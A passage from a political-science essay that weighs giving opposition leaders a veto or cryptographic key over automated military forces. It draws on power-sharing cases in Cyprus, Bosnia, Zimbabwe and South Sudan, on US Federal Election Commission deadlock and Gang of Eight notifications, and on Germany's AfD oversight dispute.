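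Much of the rest doesn't apply here. Peace agreements merge armies partly to give fighters jobs and to reassure rebels who would otherwise have to disarm, but the opposition in a settled democracy has no army. Disputes over rank and refusals to serve with old enemies don't arise among machines, although they might among the officers who supervise them. The benefit that Graham and colleagues found after civil wars may also depend on fears that are much weaker where parties have alternated in office for generations.

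The statistics for countries without a recent war are more relevant to a settled democracy. They are a reason not to expect sharing command to strengthen democracy in general, but they neither support nor rule out a narrow veto over domestic deployments.

More years of the same data would not settle the question soon. Breakdowns occurred in about 1.4% of the yearly observations, and eight of the 37 breakdowns were self-coups, so the risk of a self-coup was roughly 0.3% a year. If ten democracies gave the opposition a share of command for 40 years and it had no effect, there would still be about a 30% chance that none of them had a self-coup. That chance would fall below 5% only after nearly a century, and it would take longer still in rich democracies, where breakdowns are rarer.

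If records of Mozambique's two-signature rule survive, historians could use them to find out whether a general ever refused to sign an order and what happened next. If commanders withdrew the order, that would be the first good evidence that a rival can stop an army from moving by refusing to sign. If troops carried it out anyway, that would suggest the rule was a formality.

For automated forces, a government could also test the requirement for opposition consent before relying on it. The defence ministry's best engineers would try to move a small fleet without that consent, using the same access to factories, keys and updates that a plotter in office would have. Opposition inspectors would try to catch them. If the engineers succeeded undetected, shared command would offer little protection, however carefully the law was drafted. A useful trial would also have to measure how much the police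 and human soldiers could do without the machines.

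## Does a minority veto block necessary military action?

An opposition leader who can stop the government from seizing power might also stop it from defending the country. In political science, a veto player is anyone whose consent is needed to change a policy. Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their aims diverge.

Suppose two battalions guard a border. The president wants eight there and the opposition leader wants five, and each will accept any number closer to their own preference than the present two. The president would accept three to 13 and the opposition leader three to seven, so they can agree on any number from three to seven. Adding a vice president who wants seven doesn't change this range, because the vice president would accept any number in it. But if the opposition leader wants only three battalions,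 three is the only number both leaders will accept.

*Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* lists taxes, welfare, trade and inflation among the subjects to which researchers have applied veto player theory. Blocking a decision on these subjects usually leaves the existing rules in force, which may be tolerable. But a country under attack loses ground while its leaders argue.

The theory predicts that an attack makes agreement easier, provided that both leaders believe it is happening and want to resist it. If the attack destroys the two battalions at the border, refusing to act would leave none there, so the opposition leader who wanted three would accept anything from one to five. A late agreement is a greater danger than continued deadlock.

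If a veto blocks a deployment at home, the armed machines stay in their bases, which is where they should be except in a serious riot or an insurrection.

### Cyprus, 1960 to 1963

The closest precedent for an opposition veto over defence is Cyprus, which became independent from Britain in August 1960. That year's census counted 442,521 Greek Cypriots and 104,350 Turkish Cypriots (Plaza, 1965, *Report of the United Nations Mediator on Cyprus to the Secretary-General*). Greek Cypriots had begun an armed revolt in 1955 to unite the island with Greece, and Turkish Cypriot leaders had come to demand partition, but the independence settlement banned both union and partition.

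The Republic of Cyprus' *Constitution* (1960) required a Greek Cypriot president and a Turkish Cypriot vice-president, each elected by their own community. The first were Archbishop Makarios and Fazıl Küçük. Article 50, quoted in the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Constitution*, gave each of them a final veto, which the other could not override. The veto covered laws and government decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security, including the make-up of the army, the stationing of forces and emergency measures, but not ordinary police work. According to the Turkish Coalition of America, the two leaders also had to act jointly to introduce conscription or change the size of the security forces.

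The army was to have 2,000 men, 60% of them Greek Cypriots and 40% Turkish Cypriots. The leaders disagreed about how far to integrate it. Country Studies' *1963 Constitutional Breakdown* recounts that Makarios wanted complete integration. Küçük accepted mixed battalions but wanted each company within them to come from a single community.

A majority of the Council of Ministers, which had seven Greek Cypriot and three Turkish Cypriot members, voted for an army with mixed units throughout. Küçük vetoed the decision on October 20, 1961, the only time he used this power. Makarios then said that the country could not afford an army anyway, and planning for it stopped. Paramilitary forces developed in both communities.

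The leaders disagreed about only one level of the army's organisation, but each seems to have preferred no army to the other's version. Küçük could use his veto to block the mixed companies, but not to create separate ones.

### Who obstructed whom

Two years later, Makarios (1963) set out the Greek Cypriot case in *Suggested Measures for Facilitating the Smooth Functioning of the State*, a memorandum to Küçük. He called the veto a negative power that could prevent decisions but not deal with a problem constructively. He conceded that the loss of the army had done "no great harm", because Cyprus had more urgent uses for the money. He was more worried about what a future veto might block.

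Makarios complained at greater length about taxes. A tax law needed separate majorities among the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot members of the House who voted. If all 35 Greek Cypriots and seven of the 15 Turkish Cypriots supported a bill, the other eight could still defeat it. The state went without any tax legislation for several months, and later without an income tax law. According to Makarios, the Turkish Cypriot members blocked the bills over unrelated matters, not because they objected to the contents.

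Turkish Cypriots also had complaints. The constitution promised them 30% of civil service posts and separate municipalities in the five main towns. They said the government was not applying the ratio, and Greek Cypriot leaders resisted the municipalities. According to the Turkish government, Makarios also refused to accept a court ruling on the municipalities. A Turkish Cypriot representative could therefore see refusing to approve taxes as the only way to make the government honor these provisions.

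Küçük's position on the army also had a plausible defensive purpose. If the communities fought each other again, Turkish Cypriots would be outnumbered in most fully mixed units.

Country Studies supports parts of both accounts. The tax votes seriously limited the government's revenue, but some Greek Cypriots wanted to undermine the constitution because it barred union with Greece.

On November 30, 1963, Makarios proposed 13 amendments. They would have abolished both leaders' vetoes and the separate majorities, though each leader could still have sent a decision back for reconsideration. In return, the vice-president would have stood in for the president when he was absent. Küçük reportedly agreed to consider the proposals, but Turkey rejected all of them.

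Fighting broke out on December 21. Three days later, 650 Turkish soldiers stationed on the island under a treaty left their camp and took up positions outside Nicosia, according to UNFICYP, the United Nations peacekeeping force in Cyprus. Turkish Cypriots then left the government. They say they were forced out, while Greek Cypriots say the Turkish Cypriots left to form their own administration, the Cyprus Mail reports. With the vice-president gone, the Greek Cypriots set up a National Guard and introduced conscription by June 1964.

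The Cyprus case shows that blocking a decision in peacetime can weaken a country later. When the fighting began, Cyprus had no national army that might have separated the two sides. A mixed army might have split along the same lines, but the paramilitary forces that took its place were divided that way from the start. Nobody vetoed a response to an attack, so the case doesn't show whether Küçük would have vetoed one.

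The case also suggests that a government that cannot get its way under a veto will attack the veto itself. Tsebelis expects blocked policy to endanger the constitution in presidential systems, where a government cannot simply fall and be replaced.

### Bosnia's three commanders

Bosnia and Herzegovina has a Presidency with one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb member. Since a 2005 reform that led to the merger of the country's wartime armies, the three have commanded the armed forces by consensus, so any one of them can block a military order.

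On most other matters, two members can outvote the third, who may then declare the decision harmful to a vital interest. The declaration blocks the decision only if two-thirds of a group of legislators from the member's own side agree within ten days. For the Serb member, these are the legislators of Republika Srpska, the Serb-majority region.

The Presidency has agreed on some military missions. Bosnia sent troops to Afghanistan for more than a decade, although the war there posed little threat to any of the three communities. Its members have sometimes found it harder to agree on missions at home. In August 2021 Milorad Dodik, then the Serb member, reportedly refused to let army helicopters fight wildfires in Herzegovina.

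In early 2025 a court convicted Dodik, by then the president of Republika Srpska, of defying the international official who oversees Bosnia's peace settlement. The region's legislature responded by barring the state's police and prosecutors from working in the region. Željka Cvijanović, the Serb member of the Presidency, belonged to Dodik's party and could have blocked any use of the army against the region. The European Union temporarily reinforced its peacekeepers in Bosnia. The consensus rule may have helped prevent a civil war, but it also protected regional leaders who were defying the state.

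A dispute can harm the army even when it is about something else. In June 2026 the Presidency failed to adopt the state budget. Slaven Galić, the deputy defence minister, said this had put soldiers' pay rises and the modernisation of military equipment on hold (Dnevnik.ba's *Galić* (2026)).

Later that month, the Bosniak and Croat members outvoted Cvijanović on appointments to a commission that protects national monuments. She asked them to reconsider before using her veto (Šarenkapa, 2026, *Cvijanovićki je veto bio zadnja opcija, prvo tražila preispitivanje odluke*). Republika Srpska's assembly upheld the veto (Radio Slobodna Evropa, *Veto Cvijanović potvrđen u Skupštini RS blokirao imenovanja u Komisiji*). Denis Bećirović, the Bosniak member, said he would challenge the veto in the Constitutional Court (Кременовић, 2026, *Сарајево оспорава вето Скупштине РС на одлуку Предсједништва БиХ*).

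The three members could still agree on less contentious matters. In September they approved a new consulate in Split, Croatia, according to Sarajevo Times' *Presidency of BiH holds Regular Session* (2026). Cvijanović and Bećirović both returned as members of the new Presidency that took office on November 16 (tportal's *Službeno je*, 2026).

These decisions in 2026 show how easily rivals who share power can quarrel over money and appointments. But none was an order to deploy troops, so they are little evidence of how the rivals would respond to an invasion. Bosnia can also rely on foreign peacekeepers, which makes deadlock less dangerous there than in most countries.

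### Deadlock at the Federal Election Commission

Researchers have counted deadlocks at the US Federal Election Commission (FEC), where neither party may hold more than three of the six seats and important decisions need four votes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission (FEC)*, Congress chose this structure in the 1970s to prevent partisan enforcement of campaign-finance law. An opposition veto over domestic deployments would have a similar purpose.

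The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, examined all 1,996 requests for the FEC's advice on the law between 1975 and 2018. It counted a request as deadlocked if the commission left any question in it unanswered. The Washington Times (2012) reported figures for votes on enforcement.

| Type of decision | Earlier deadlock rate | Later deadlock rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for legal advice | 4.9% a year, 1975–2007 | 24.1% a year, 2008–2018 |
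| Votes on enforcement | 1% in the four years to 2007 | More than 13% in the next four years |

The four-vote rule was the same in both periods, so it cannot explain the increase by itself. Tsebelis's theory would suggest that the two sides had moved further apart. One member's vote also changed the pattern. By 2024 a Democrat was voting with the three Republicans to loosen limits on political money, according to AllSides' *How the Federal Election Commission Went From Deadlock to Deregulation* (2024).

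The enforcement percentages understate the change because they don't reflect the drop in the commission's total votes, from 2,600 in the earlier four years to 760 in the later four. A body can become less active without recording a deadlock if its members stop bringing cases they expect to lose.

Defenders of the commission see less of a problem. The Washington Examiner's *Is FEC deadlock good or not?* says ties typically make up less than 5% of substantive votes, occasionally rising to between 20% and 30%, and attributes them mainly to disagreement about what the law means. At a 2023 congressional hearing, Democrats complained of gridlock while Republicans called it a feature of the design (Roll Call, *Democrats rap FEC gridlock that Republicans say is a feature*, 2023). Deadlock rates can't settle this argument because they count a tie that lets a real violation go unpunished the same as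 one that saves an innocent candidate from a partisan penalty.

Even a low deadlock rate would matter if a military veto covered many orders. Suppose a war requires ten approvals, each with the same independent chance of deadlock. At 4.9%, the chance that at least one deadlocks is 1 − 0.951¹⁰, or about 39%. At 24.1%, it is about 94%. Requiring consent once, at the start of a war, would carry much less risk than requiring it for every new operation.

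### A commission without enough members

The FEC lost its quorum in spring 2025, a more serious problem than ties. President Trump moved to fire a Democratic commissioner, and several Republicans resigned, until only two members remained, both Democrats. The commission needs four to take enforcement action or issue advice, and it went through most of the 2026 midterm campaign without them.

Pending enforcement cases rose from 154 to 307 in a year, according to *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (Greenwood, 2026). Roughly a third of the backlog is now close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The Senate was due to vote on December 7 on two Republican nominees who would restore the quorum, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026).

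The former Republican commissioners who urged the Senate to act still defended the even split between the parties. But they warned that it protects against partisan control only if enough members of both parties are in office. In a military system that requires consent, an empty seat could have the same effect as a refusal. A law sharing command authority would therefore need a way to fill vacancies quickly without relying on the president.

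### How far a regulator resembles a military command

The Federal Election Commission is like a shared command because neither party can act alone, and nothing changes when they disagree. But it rules on the contest between the parties, so it is a better guide to deployments around an election than to the defence of a border. Around an election, members of either party have reason to see a threat in an order that their rivals consider routine.

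But the commission can take years over a case, and few people notice when it fails to decide. An opposition leader who refused to send reinforcements to a city under bombardment would face pressure from voters and colleagues within hours. Presidents nominate the commissioners, who do not lead their parties or expect to run the government after the next election. A disastrous refusal would therefore hurt an opposition leader more than a commissioner, though the opposition leader would also benefit more if the government looked incompetent.

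The FEC's rates are therefore more useful as evidence that the same rule can work for decades and then work much less well as the parties grow apart. A country that adopted an opposition veto in calm times would have to expect the same decline if its parties grew apart. The rates should not be used to forecast how a military veto would perform.

### Honest disagreement

Küçük's veto was probably good-faith blocking, because he objected to the order itself and offered an alternative. A veto exists partly to allow such refusals, so preventing them all would make it pointless. But a law can make them less frequent. If the Cypriot constitution had specified how to mix Greek and Turkish Cypriots within the army's units, as well as their overall ratio, the two leaders would have had one less reason to quarrel.

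The law could also provide an interim arrangement while talks continue. In Cyprus, the first mixed battalions could have formed with separate companies, subject to review after two years. For a border deployment, the two sides could approve the smallest force both accept and then argue about the rest. Better intelligence would help where the leaders share a goal but disagree about the facts.

A court could break a tie over whether a domestic deployment is legal. Law professor Dan Tokaji similarly proposes that federal courts break the FEC's ties, according to his abstract on the Election Law Blog. He opposes giving the commission an odd number of members because the dominant party could then turn enforcement against its main competitor. Judges are less suited to deciding whether an air strike would work, and they might need more time than a war allows.

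### Trading consent for something else

A leader with no objection to an order may also refuse it to gain something unrelated, such as a tax cut, a post for an ally or an end to a corruption investigation. This tactic works best when delay would hurt the government much more than the leader. It works poorly during a full-scale invasion, because refusing would endanger the leader's own supporters and few people would believe a threat to do so. It works better with a peacekeeping mission or a purchase of new drones, which the government may want badly and the opposition can easily do without.

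Keeping budgets, appointments and purchases outside the veto would remove many of these opportunities. But changes to the keys and software of automated forces would still need an opposition leader's consent, so that leader could hold up an urgent update to win a concession.

Bosnia's ordinary veto has some useful restraints. A member must claim a vital interest and persuade two-thirds of a group of legislators, and a rival can contest the result in court. A military version could require the opposition leader to give written reasons and win support from a few senior colleagues with security clearance. It could also require the reasons to be published once secrecy was no longer necessary. These steps would expose a leader who used the veto to press an obviously unrelated demand, but a leader could usually find a military reason to put in writing. Politicians from the same side may also support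 almost any veto, as Republika Srpska's assembly did in the monuments dispute.

It is also hard to say what counts as unrelated. Makarios considered the tax votes an abuse, while Turkish Cypriots wanted the government to carry out other parts of the same settlement. If a government ignored a court order to release an opposition politician, the opposition leader could reasonably refuse to approve armed patrols until the politician was free. A strict ban on bargaining would prevent this too. A better rule would limit demands to the government's legal obligations, though the two sides would still argue about what those were.

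### Deadlock that an enemy can use

An enemy might attack while the leaders were already arguing, or begin with something ambiguous, such as sabotage by men without uniforms. The opposition leader might then honestly doubt that an attack was under way. An enemy could also threaten or bribe one keyholder, which would be easier than defeating an army. Foreign influence can also be more open. In Cyprus, Turkey rejected Makarios's amendments before the Turkish Cypriots had responded. Keyholders in small countries may often depend on a foreign patron in this way.

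Self-defence exemptions, fallbacks for unreachable keyholders and consent given in advance would leave an enemy less to gain from a veto, which partly answers the argument that a veto weakens deterrence. They would help little with ambiguous sabotage, because someone would still have to decide whether it counts as an attack.

Under a deadline rule, an order would go ahead if the opposition leader did not answer within two hours. This would stop a leader from blocking an order by avoiding the decision, but an explicit refusal would still block it. Like the fallbacks, the rule would be much safer for foreign defence than for deployments at home.

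No remedy removes the danger completely. Suppose one in 50 requests for consent concerns a real emergency outside the exemptions, and an opposition leader wrongly refuses one in ten of those. The veto would then block a necessary order once in 500 requests. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage one such failure would do and how likely a seizure of power would be without the veto. People who think a coup is very unlikely will object to almost any risk of a blocked order in wartime.

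### What evidence would settle the dispute

Bosnia could provide the most useful records. Historians could list every military request that has reached the Presidency since 2006, how long the members took to decide, who refused and what they asked for in return. They would also need to interview officers, who may have dropped plans they expected a member to block. If the Presidency approved nearly every urgent request in time, the fear of paralysis would look exaggerated. Frequent delays followed by concessions on jobs or money would support the critics.

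War games could test cases that have not occurred. Researchers could ask experienced politicians from rival parties to play a president and an opposition leader, then present them with real attacks, false alarms and disguised attempts to seize power. Varying the deadline and the quality of the intelligence would show whether time pressure or poor information causes more mistakes. Players should be allowed to bargain over unrelated issues in only some of the games. Because the players would know that nobody could die, their refusal rates might not match those of real leaders. But if they could not reliably tell a defensive order from an attempt to seize power, even with good intelligence and several hours to decide, a real opposition leader would probably do no better.

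## Are opposition leaders bypassed when it matters?

An opposition leader can refuse an order only if the government asks for consent. No US president has to ask, so American practice offers no evidence of how a government would treat a real veto. It does show how one administration treated the Gang of Eight around four military operations in just over a year, when informing them required little more than eight phone calls.

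Republicans led both chambers throughout. The four Republicans in the group were Speaker Mike Johnson, Senate majority leader John Thune, and the chairs of the intelligence committees, Rick Crawford and Tom Cotton. The four Democrats were the minority leaders, Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, and the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner.

### Who heard before the operations of 2025 and 2026

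On June 21, 2025, American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites in Iran. Ferris and Rimmer, in *Trump administration briefed top Republicans before Iran strikes, but not some Democrats*, report that Johnson and Thune knew beforehand. Schumer got a call just under an hour before the strikes, and was told that military action was imminent but not which country it would hit. Officials tried several times to reach Jeffries and failed. Axios' *Jeffries fumes at Trump for blindsiding Congress on Iran strikes* (2025) reports that Himes and Warner heard only afterwards, although their Republican counterparts had heard in advance.

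Some later reports, including Abdalla's *Marco Rubio briefs senior members of Congress on Iran*, say the eight had no notice in June. That is true of the eight as a group, because nobody convened them. Two days after the strikes, Jeffries was still asking for a Gang of Eight briefing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hakeem Jeffries says ‘Gang of Eight’ has yet to be briefed*.

Secrecy alone doesn't explain whom the administration called. About a week earlier, it had briefed Schumer, along with Johnson and Thune, before Israel attacked Iran (Axios' *Trump administration briefed lawmakers before Israeli strikes* (2025)). If the White House had wanted to tell as few people as possible, it could have left out all four intelligence committee leaders instead of only the two Democrats. It may have feared that the Democrats would leak the plan or object to it.

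In the next operation, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on January 3, 2026. Schumer's spokesperson said that nobody had notified any of the eight, Republican or Democrat, beforehand, according to Semafor's *How Trump kept Republicans behind his Maduro campaign*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that officials called members of Congress immediately afterwards (Scripps News' *Democrats slam Trump for not notifying Congress before Maduro raid*, 2026). He called the raid a "trigger-based" mission, which could go ahead only when several conditions coincided, and said that advance notice would have endangered it. Trump said that "Congress has a tendency to leak" (Michigan Public, 2026).

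Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, pointed out that the forces had rehearsed the raid for months (Washington Examiner's *Rubio says Maduro capture was ‘trigger-based operation’*). Uncertain timing might rule out a call an hour beforehand, but not a general briefing weeks earlier. The danger of a leak is a better reason for secrecy, since a warning to Maduro could have cost American soldiers their lives.

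The administration worked much harder to persuade its own party. Semafor reports that, by Rubio's count, cabinet secretaries had briefed sceptical Republicans 23 times in four months. After the raid, Republican Senator Mike Lee questioned whether it was constitutional. Less than two hours later, he said that Rubio had called him and that the raid was probably lawful. Democratic Senator Andy Kim complained that Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had assured senators weeks earlier that the campaign was not about regime change.

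The eight heard much more before the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Rubio and the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, briefed them by video on February 24. *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (Gringlas, 2026) reports that Rubio telephoned all eight on the night of the attack and reached seven. The Washington Post named Himes as the one he missed, according to *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (Washington Examiner, 2026). The armed services committees were notified after the strikes had begun.

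However, the February 24 briefing left out a possible aim of the war. *How Trump decided to go to war* (Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a New York Times article based mostly on anonymous accounts, reports that Rubio and Ratcliffe covered the intelligence, the possible timing and the chance of a deal, but that Rubio never mentioned that the administration was considering regime change. Six days earlier, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had presented a campaign to topple Iran's government as one of the president's options. The opening strikes killed the country's supreme leader.

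Rubio may not have seen regime change as the aim. On the Monday after the attack, he said the goal was to weaken Iran's missile forces and sink its navy (Jewish Insider, 2026). According to The Times of Israel's *'Trump’s hawkish thinking aligned with Netanyahu’s'* (2026), he and Ratcliffe had scornfully dismissed Israeli ideas about regime change on February 12. The eight also had reason to raise the subject themselves, because Trump had said publicly that month that regime change might be the best outcome. Rubio's omission left the four Republicans as uninformed as the four Democrats.

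After a ceasefire, American forces struck Iran again on July 7. Trump's formal letter to Congress was dated July 10, according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026). The War Powers Resolution requires this report within 48 hours, so the letter was almost certainly late. The report must go to the Speaker and the president pro tempore of the Senate, who is normally the majority party's longest-serving senator. Both were Republicans, so the law did not require Trump to send the report to anyone in the opposition.

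| Operation | Advance notice to the four Republicans | Advance notice to the four Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, June 2025 | All four | Schumer only, without the name of the country |
| Venezuela, January 2026 | None | None |
| Iran, February 2026 | All four | All four at a briefing four days before; three on the night |
| Iran, July 2026 | None reported | None reported |

Republicans were also unhappy with what they heard. In March, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, complained that members were not getting nearly enough information about war plans (The New York Times' *Republicans Know This War Is Going Badly* (2026)). A briefing by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, angered both parties in September (Roll Call's *Pentagon official’s ‘contemptuous’ briefing sparks bipartisan ire* (2026)). The administration seems to have been reluctant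 to inform Congress in general, but more willing to make exceptions for its allies.

### What the law required

The notification statute probably did not cover any of the four operations. It applies to covert action, in which the government hides its role, and exempts traditional military activities. American commanders ran all four operations, and the government acknowledged them. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt was probably right, as far as this statute is concerned, when she said in June 2025 that the White House "was not obligated to call anyone", as Axios reported.

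The Maduro raid is the least clear case. Trump had confirmed in October 2025 that he had authorized CIA action in Venezuela. Secret CIA action there would have required a finding and a report to the intelligence committees or the eight, but that duty would not have covered the raid by soldiers. The administration also described the raid as law enforcement, and a House Republican Policy Committee memo defended it as the arrest of a fugitive abroad. The statute also exempts traditional law enforcement.

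Notice of covert operations is a legal duty, and the eight can stand in for the full committees only when the subject is covert action. Briefing the eight before an open attack by the armed forces is only a custom. News reports often confuse the law with the custom. An article on the website of the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) wrongly says that the administration must notify the eight of most intelligence operations, and Scripps News wrongly calls notice of covert operations customary.

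Critics of the Maduro raid contrasted it with the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, which Barack Obama's administration briefed the eight about. But Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, said the agency carried out the bin Laden raid under its own legal authority. That raid was a covert action until Obama announced it, so the notification statute applied.

The War Powers Resolution does cover open attacks. It requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, but it doesn't specify whom he must consult. Hegseth said in June 2025 that the administration had met the law's notification requirements by telling members "after the planes were safely out" (PolitiFact's *Did Trump violate War Powers Act by bombing Iran* (2025)). That may satisfy the reporting rule, but it was not prior consultation.

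Rubio promised in a letter to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Trump would seek authorization before any major military operation in Venezuela, "circumstances permitting". A president could invoke that qualification whenever asking was inconvenient. An opposition leader who wanted reliable notice of overt operations would need a new law specifying who must be told and how long before an attack.

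### Zimbabwe's two security councils

A government can also give an opposition leader a seat on a council but make decisions elsewhere. Morgan Tsvangirai, who led Zimbabwe's Movement for Democratic Change, finished ahead of President Robert Mugabe in the first round of the 2008 election. He withdrew from the runoff because of violence against his supporters. The Joint Operations Command, a committee of military, police, prison and intelligence chiefs, had reportedly directed the violence. The committee dated from the white-minority government's war against Mugabe's guerrillas and their allies in the 1970s.

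Under a power-sharing agreement, Tsvangirai became prime minister in February 2009, while Mugabe remained president and commander in chief. A new law set up a National Security Council, which was supposed to replace the Joint Operations Command. Mugabe chaired the council, and Tsvangirai sat on it with ministers from all three governing parties. The security chiefs also attended.

The council was supposed to meet monthly, but it first met at the end of July and rarely met after that. The Joint Operations Command reportedly kept meeting without Tsvangirai. In 2011 a serving brigadier, Douglas Nyikayaramba, publicly called the prime minister a threat to national security. The army later promoted Nyikayaramba. The arrangement ended when Mugabe won the July 2013 election, with the security chiefs still loyal to him.

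Tsvangirai's seat let him question the commanders when Mugabe called a meeting, but it gave him no power to stop an order. The commanders could also settle anything important before they arrived. Because the older body met in secret, outsiders cannot say which decisions it took or how often it overruled the official council.

### Riek Machar's detention

South Sudan's government has twice removed the same opposition leader from a post that a peace agreement guaranteed him. Riek Machar became first vice president in April 2016, after more than two years of civil war against President Salva Kiir. Fighting broke out in the capital, Juba, that July, and Machar fled. The agreement let the leaders of his movement choose his replacement. Some who had stayed in Juba nominated Taban Deng Gai, and Kiir appointed him.

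Machar returned to the post in February 2020 under a second agreement. His party also received the defence ministry, which his wife, Angelina Teny, ran. In March 2023, Kiir dismissed her and transferred the ministry to his own party by decree.

In March 2025 a militia overran an army base in the northern town of Nasir, and the government blamed Machar. On March 26 an armed convoy arrived at his house and soldiers confined him there. According to his party, the defence minister and the head of national security led the convoy. If so, a minister whose post was first assigned to Machar's party helped detain him.

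Two weeks later, some members of the party named one of its ministers, Stephen Par Kuol, as interim leader. Machar's deputy, Nathaniel Oyet, rejected the appointment. In September 2025 the authorities charged Machar with murder, treason and crimes against humanity, and Kiir suspended him from office. His party calls the charges political. His trial opened in Juba on September 22 and was still under way in early 2026, as fighting spread and the country prepared for a national election planned for December.

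The court may yet establish whether Machar had anything to do with the attack on Nasir. A rule against ever arresting a keyholder would protect even one who had started a rebellion. But Kiir decided to detain Machar months before any court heard the evidence, and he could use the armed forces as he chose as soon as soldiers confined Machar to his home.

### The AfD and the intelligence panel

In Germany, a parliamentary majority can keep opposition parties off the Parliamentary Oversight Panel, which supervises the federal intelligence services. Each member needs the votes of a majority of the whole Bundestag, now 316. In June 2025, both of the AfD's candidates and Heidi Reichinnek of the Left fell short, while the Greens, also in opposition, won a seat.

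The AfD's opponents made the serious argument that people whom the domestic intelligence service was watching could not supervise it. In May the service had classified the party as right-wing extremist, although it suspended the label while the party challenged it in court. The opponents also feared that secrets would reach Russia or China. In 2024 police had arrested an aide to the AfD politician Maximilian Krah on suspicion of spying for China, and a court later convicted the aide.

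The AfD replied that it was the largest opposition party, with more than ten million votes, and that parliamentary oversight exists to let the opposition check the government. It also objected that the service which had labelled it extremist answers to an interior minister from a rival party. The panel had included an AfD member from 2018 to 2021.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted such an exclusion in 1986, when it allowed the Bundestag to leave the Greens, then a new party that many members distrusted, off a small body that approved the intelligence services' budgets. The majority cited the need for secrecy, and two judges dissented. A Green is now the oversight panel's deputy chair. Another party could conceivably gain acceptance in the same way, though the case against the AfD is more serious.

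### What a cryptographic share would change

If weapons rejected every order that lacked an opposition leader's signature, a government could not use them without contacting that leader. In June 2025, officials would have had to reach the leader before the aircraft could release a bomb. They would also have had to disclose more than they told Schumer, provided the signature covered the target's location and the leader's own staff could read the order.

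The same requirement would have helped a little in February 2026. A keyholder who saw the order to strike the supreme leader's compound would have known that the war was starting with an attack on Iran's leadership. But an order contains targets and times, not the president's reasons. A keyholder could approve the bombing of a naval base without knowing it was the first step in a much larger plan.

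The American calls also suggest how often a government would need a substitute keyholder. On the nights of the two Iran operations, officials reportedly tried to reach six Democrats and missed two, Jeffries in June and Himes in February. Six calls are too few to estimate a rate, and officials would probably try harder if they needed an answer. But an opposition leader could easily be out of reach on a weekend night without anyone acting in bad faith, so a fallback meant for rare disasters might be used within the first year.

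A locked force would have given Zimbabwe's commanders less reason to meet separately, because the machines would still have needed Tsvangirai's signature whatever the commanders agreed. But people carried out the 2008 violence, including soldiers, party militias and veterans of the 1970s war, and a lock on machines would not have stopped them.

Cryptography would not help a party in the AfD's position, because the machines would accept whichever keys the law required the ministry to install. A law that automatically gave a key to the largest opposition party would give one to the AfD today.

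A compromise would be to let only a court disqualify a keyholder's party, under strict conditions. In Germany, six of the eight judges in the responsible chamber of the Constitutional Court must agree before it bans a party. A similar rule for keys would stop a governing majority from removing its main rival by a simple vote just before an election, but only while the court remained independent.

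### When the government removes the keyholder

Arrest is harder to guard against. A veto may even make it more likely, since a government that needs a leader's consent gains more by removing him than one that can ignore him. Machar's case suggests that the arrest would come early and that human soldiers would carry it out, which they could do while the locked machines stayed in their bases.

If the leader refused to sign after his arrest and nobody could replace him, the machines would stay locked, and to that extent he would keep his share of command authority. The government would then try to force him to sign or find someone else entitled to sign.

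Extra keyholders can make coercion easier. Suppose the government has a probability p of catching each opposition keyholder on the first night, the arrests are independent, and anyone it catches gives in. With one keyholder, it obtains consent with probability p. If there are three keyholders and the consent of any two is enough, it needs to catch at least two, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. This is higher than p when p is between 1/2 and 1.

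| Chance of catching each keyholder | One keyholder | Any two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

Requiring two of three keyholders is safer against coercion than relying on one only if the government would catch each keyholder less than half the time. When all the keyholders live in the capital and the security services are loyal to the government, a single keyholder would be safer. Requiring all three is safest against coercion however likely each is to be caught, but one illness would block an order. Keeping one keyholder abroad would help more than adding another in the same parliament building.

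A government can also get an opposition keyholder replaced, even if only the opposition's own members may choose the successor. Kiir got round a similar rule in 2016 with the help of a few members of Machar's movement, and Cambodia's assembly had earlier found a willing replacement within Ranariddh's party. Somebody has to decide which faction speaks for a divided party, and if the government does, it effectively chooses the keyholder.

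Opposition leaders could avoid the problem by naming their successors in advance. A new leader would sign an ordered list of perhaps ten people when taking office, and the machines would accept a replacement key only from the next person on it. Neither the president nor a breakaway faction could add a name. The list would have to stay secret, or the government would know whom to arrest, and the leader would need to revise it when someone changed sides. If the government jailed all ten, the machines would stay locked until after the next election, which it might never hold.

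Legal immunity would add little protection. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from arrest while they attend its sessions, except for "Treason, Felony and Breach of the Peace". The charges against Machar would fall within that exception.

A government could also borrow forces that the lock doesn't cover. Uganda sent troops to Juba in March 2025 to support Kiir, shortly before Machar was detained, and no South Sudanese keyholder could have stopped them.

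### A test from January 2027

In the American cases, every Republican in the Gang of Eight belonged to their chamber's majority and every Democrat to the minority. The White House may therefore have told Crawford and Cotton about the June 2025 strikes because they were Republicans, or because they chaired the intelligence committees.

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, so from January 2027 they are due to hold the posts of Speaker, Senate majority leader and chair of both intelligence committees, while Trump remains president. If his officials then call the Republican minority leaders first and the Democratic chairs late or not at all, party will be the better explanation. If they call the Democratic chairs promptly, the office probably mattered more. Either house could make the comparison easier by asking its members to record the time of each call and what the caller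 told them. The comparison would have to cover several operations, because one missed call proves very little.

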